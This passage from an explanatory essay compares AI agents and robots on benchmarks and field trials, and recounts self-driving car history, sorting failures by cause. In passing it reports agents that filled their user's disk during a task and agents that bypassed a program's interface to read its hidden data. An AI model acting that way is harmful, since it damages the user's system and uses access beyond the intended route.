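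A task counts as fully completed only if everything is right at the end, while a separate partial score gives credit for each of about 27 checkpoints per task.

| Model, up to 500 steps | Fully completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |

A partial score of 54.8 per cent doesn't mean that Opus 4.8 finished half of its work. The fully completed tasks contribute 20.6 points, so its average on the others was

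(54.8 − 20.6) / 79.4 ≈ 43 per cent

An expenses claim that is 43 per cent right is of little use. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents could usually operate the programs and write code. They failed because they forgot requirements, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work. In one task, a chat message changed the rules for approving purchases while the agent was reading another request. The message reached the agent's screen intact, but the agent kept following the old rules. Pasting the message into the agent's instructions might well have prevented this, but it would also have told the agent that the message mattered, which goes beyond perfect input as defined earlier.

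Some agents completed a step in a way that caused problems for their user. One found that the computer had only 398 megabytes of free disk space and still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which ended up filling the disk. In about a third of the trials with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface, for example by reading a program's hidden data instead of using its menus.

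METR, which tests what AI systems can do, had already found in 2025 that a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. It rated software tasks by how many of 16 features of messy real work they had, such as a changing environment or irreversible mistakes. Each additional feature went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. Models improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, which is encouraging for the engineering claim. But no task had more than half of the features, so the study provides little evidence about work as messy as running a shop.

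*OSWorld 2.0* extends this finding to ordinary computer work. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11 per cent were easy for the agents, and 44 per cent were hard. For example, a person closes a moving pop-up window without thinking, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the window was a few seconds earlier.

### Language models directing robots

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could direct a robot to deliver butter in an office. They used a wheeled robot that avoids obstacles by itself, so that the models didn't have to control motors or a gripper. Each model received photographs and a map, and could send the robot to a place, turn it or message people. Three people operated the same robot with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the building or the tasks beforehand.

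| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Identify the bag with the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until someone takes the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
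| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Each model attempted each task only five times, so a single success is worth 20 per cent and small differences mean little. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Opus 4.1's 60 per cent on route planning mostly to luck. But the gap between models and people is too large for luck to explain. The experiment also comes close to a test of perfect input, since the photographs and controls were good enough for people who had never seen the office. The models' typical mistakes included returning to the charger before anyone had taken the butter. A Gemini model that Google had trained for robotics averaged 27 per cent, less than the general Gemini model.

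In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on several robots, mostly in simulation. The results depended heavily on which controls the models received. When models moved a robot arm directly, they completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. They did far better when a *vision-language-action model*, a network trained to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements, suggested each movement for them to accept or change. But every combined system did worse on familiar tasks than this network alone, because the language models overruled good suggestions. On three new tasks that the network could never complete by itself, some of the stronger language models improved the results slightly.

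Berman and colleagues also varied the inputs. Extra views such as depth maps hardly helped with the robot arm. A cursor helped more. The model could place it on the camera image to learn what was at that point and how far away it was, and this raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks from 6 to 32 per cent. For a four-legged robot that walks by itself, telling the model the robot's heading in degrees improved every model's navigation. So part of the problem was missing input that engineers can easily supply, but Mythos Preview still failed about two thirds of the time on the arm tasks, even with the cursor.

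For tasks that require direct control, the researchers paused the simulation while the model computed its response. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models produced 0.2 to 0.4, so without a separate fast controller they would have to be 200 to 400 times faster. Even with the simulation paused, no model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor, so speed wasn't the only obstacle.

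Two model generations can also be compared on the same robot hardware. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes two teams of employees without robotics experience who programmed robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the other. At that time, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't connect to the robot on its own. In *Project Fetch* (2026), Ilie, Freeman and Troy gave Opus 4.7 the programming tasks without a human team. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's steps. The model finished five tasks, including reading the sensors and detecting the ball, in about 12 minutes on average, compared with 264 minutes for the faster human team.

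Opus 4.7 then failed to bring the ball back. Its program got the dog behind the ball but pushed the ball with too little control. The employees' programs had also failed at this, although the employees could nudge the ball back using a handheld controller, correcting its path as it rolled. One researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, so known methods can solve this task. Ilie and colleagues expect that current models could do it with more time and better supporting software.

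These are short tasks in prepared settings. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, robots in general become less reliable on tasks with many steps and in variable places such as homes. Epoch AI considers the main bottleneck to be handling new objects, places and tasks without much retraining, which developers rarely demonstrate. Robots are also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, though speed matters less for jobs such as tidying an empty house.

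### The same model with two scores

A *harness* is the software around a model that passes on observations, carries out actions and manages what stays in the context window. A result from September 2026 shows how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small video games without instructions. An agent receives the screen as a grid of coloured cells, sends simple commands, and has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent.

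On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models, and says it isn't claiming Astra has general intelligence.

The model was the same both times, and the games sent it complete and exact frames. Most of the missing points were therefore lost because of how the system handled its history, and engineers recovered them without changing the model's weights. This strongly supports one part of the engineering claim, since anyone who had seen only the first score might have concluded that the model lacked some kind of reasoning. It supports the sufficiency claim less, because Astra already had its inputs and controls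 when it scored 62.7 per cent. The model alone needed help from the harness to do better, but if we count the harness as part of the agent, the second system is simply a better agent.

The result doesn't show that a better harness would help a model run a robot or a shop as much as it helped with the games. The games wait for the next command, allow only a few kinds of action and can be restarted after a mistake. In a café, milk can go sour while the model is computing its next action, the webcam doesn't capture everything, and the day can't be restarted. A harness can save only what the model has observed, so it would have no record of a leak that the cameras missed.

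Some later results on OSWorld 2.0 don't measure the model alone and aren't directly comparable with the table above. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) adds a separate component that can run commands on the computer without going through the screen, and *RSIAgent* (2026) reports results only for the 82 of 108 tasks that work offline.

### Thirteen years from the race to the taxi

Self-driving cars are the longest trial of machines with good sensors and real controls. In 2007, six driverless cars finished the Urban Challenge, a 60-mile race through staged city traffic on a closed air base, organised by the American defence research agency DARPA. Most of the finishers used the same rotating *lidar*, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix. Sensors became better and cheaper in those 13 years, but the ones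 used in 2007 were already good enough for traffic on a closed course.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. American investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car's safety driver was looking at a phone.

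Whether the car lacked input again depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The planning software never received the information that a pedestrian was crossing, but the car as a whole had the data it needed. A better lidar would not have helped if the software had treated its data the same way.

Developers also had to show that their cars were safe, which takes a long time because serious accidents are rare. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would drive n miles without a death with probability exp(−1.09n / 100 million), and this falls to 5 per cent at

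n = ln(20) × 100 million / 1.09 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Developers can shorten this by using simulations and counting less serious crashes. In 2025, researchers, most of them employed by Waymo, reported on 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have on the same kinds of roads.

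An optimist can count this history as evidence for the engineering claim, because patient work on known problems eventually produced a reliable service. But the methods also changed, as neural networks became much better at recognising objects in images from 2012 onwards and developers rebuilt their systems around them. Whether only engineering remained in 2007 depends on whether we count this change as a larger version of an old idea or as a new idea.

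Developers still disagree about which sensors a self-driving car needs. Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, and its head, Elon Musk, called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019. He argues that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and a good enough network should suffice. Human driving does show that some function from images to steering works, but it doesn't show that Tesla's network computes one, and a car's cameras don't match human eyes in every respect. In 2024, American regulators began investigating Tesla's driving software after crashes in sun glare, fog and dust. Lidar measures distance without daylight, so it can supply some of the information a camera misses, though heavy fog weakens it too.

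By February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Baidu's service in China had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025. Elon Musk had predicted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis in 2020, but its service started in Austin in June 2025 and was much smaller than Waymo's or Baidu's. Tesla initially put an employee in each car, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026.

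These services still operate only in chosen areas, and remote staff answer queries that a car sends when its software is uncertain. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's software can treat a dark light as a stop sign, but the cars also sent staff requests for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that some cars stood waiting and blocked traffic. That month, Waymo also recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses.

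### Sorting the failures

The table groups failures from these trials by main cause. The last column gives the likely result of supplying perfect input. Most of its entries are judgements, because researchers tested something like this in only a few cases.

| Cause | Reported failures | With perfect input |
|---|---|---|
| Input missing | Models steered a robot towards stairs before anyone told them it had wheels; models lost track of a robot's heading | Failure disappears or shrinks |
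| Input present but misused | Claudius passed up $100 for a $15 six-pack; office agents ignored a new message; Uber's software kept relabelling a pedestrian | Mostly remains |
| Memory or learning lacking | Claudius brought back discounts within days; office agents lost details they had read earlier | Shrinks if the relevant history is part of the input |
| Goal misjudged or abandoned | Claudius put pleasing customers before profit; an office agent filled its user's disk; a robot left before anyone took the butter | Remains |
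| Physical control | Models couldn't make a humanoid stand up; the robot dog lost control of the ball | Remains |

Some failures belong in two rows. The Uber car's software misused its input partly because it discarded what it had recorded, and Claudius gave discounts at first because of poor judgement and later because of poor memory.

In the Butter-Bench trials, the models began to avoid stairs after Sharrock and colleagues told them that the robot had wheels. The researchers add that nobody could list every such fact for a more complex robot. Berman and colleagues replaced camera images with detailed written descriptions. This helped older Claude models, which had trouble working out positions from images, but slightly hurt the newer Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which got more from the images than the descriptions contained.

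A better camera wouldn't fix most of the failures in the second and fourth rows, so they count against the sufficiency claim, but they don't prove that there is a conceptual barrier. Anthropic reduced Claudius's losses with procedures, and it suspects that many of the remaining mistakes come from training that rewards helpfulness. Developers could change that training. But each procedure covers a mistake somebody has already seen, and the employees kept finding new mistakes.

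Newer models often did better with similar inputs and controls. On OSWorld 2.0, with one action per step, Opus 4.7 fully completed 13.9 per cent of tasks and Opus 4.8 completed 18.5 per cent. In the robot tests by Berman and colleagues, a combined score (0 to 1) rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. On several simple control tasks, most of the newer models did hardly better than older ones on the first attempt but improved much more after seeing their own failures. According to Ilie and colleagues, Anthropic had made no concerted effort to make its models better at robotics.

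Progress was uneven. Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at correcting an incomplete turn but worse at getting around invisible walls, where the score fell from 15 to 3 per cent. Berman and colleagues also asked various models to steer a real robot dog once around the office corridors using only its camera. The models missed openings or wrongly concluded that they had already turned a corner, and none of them completed the loop.
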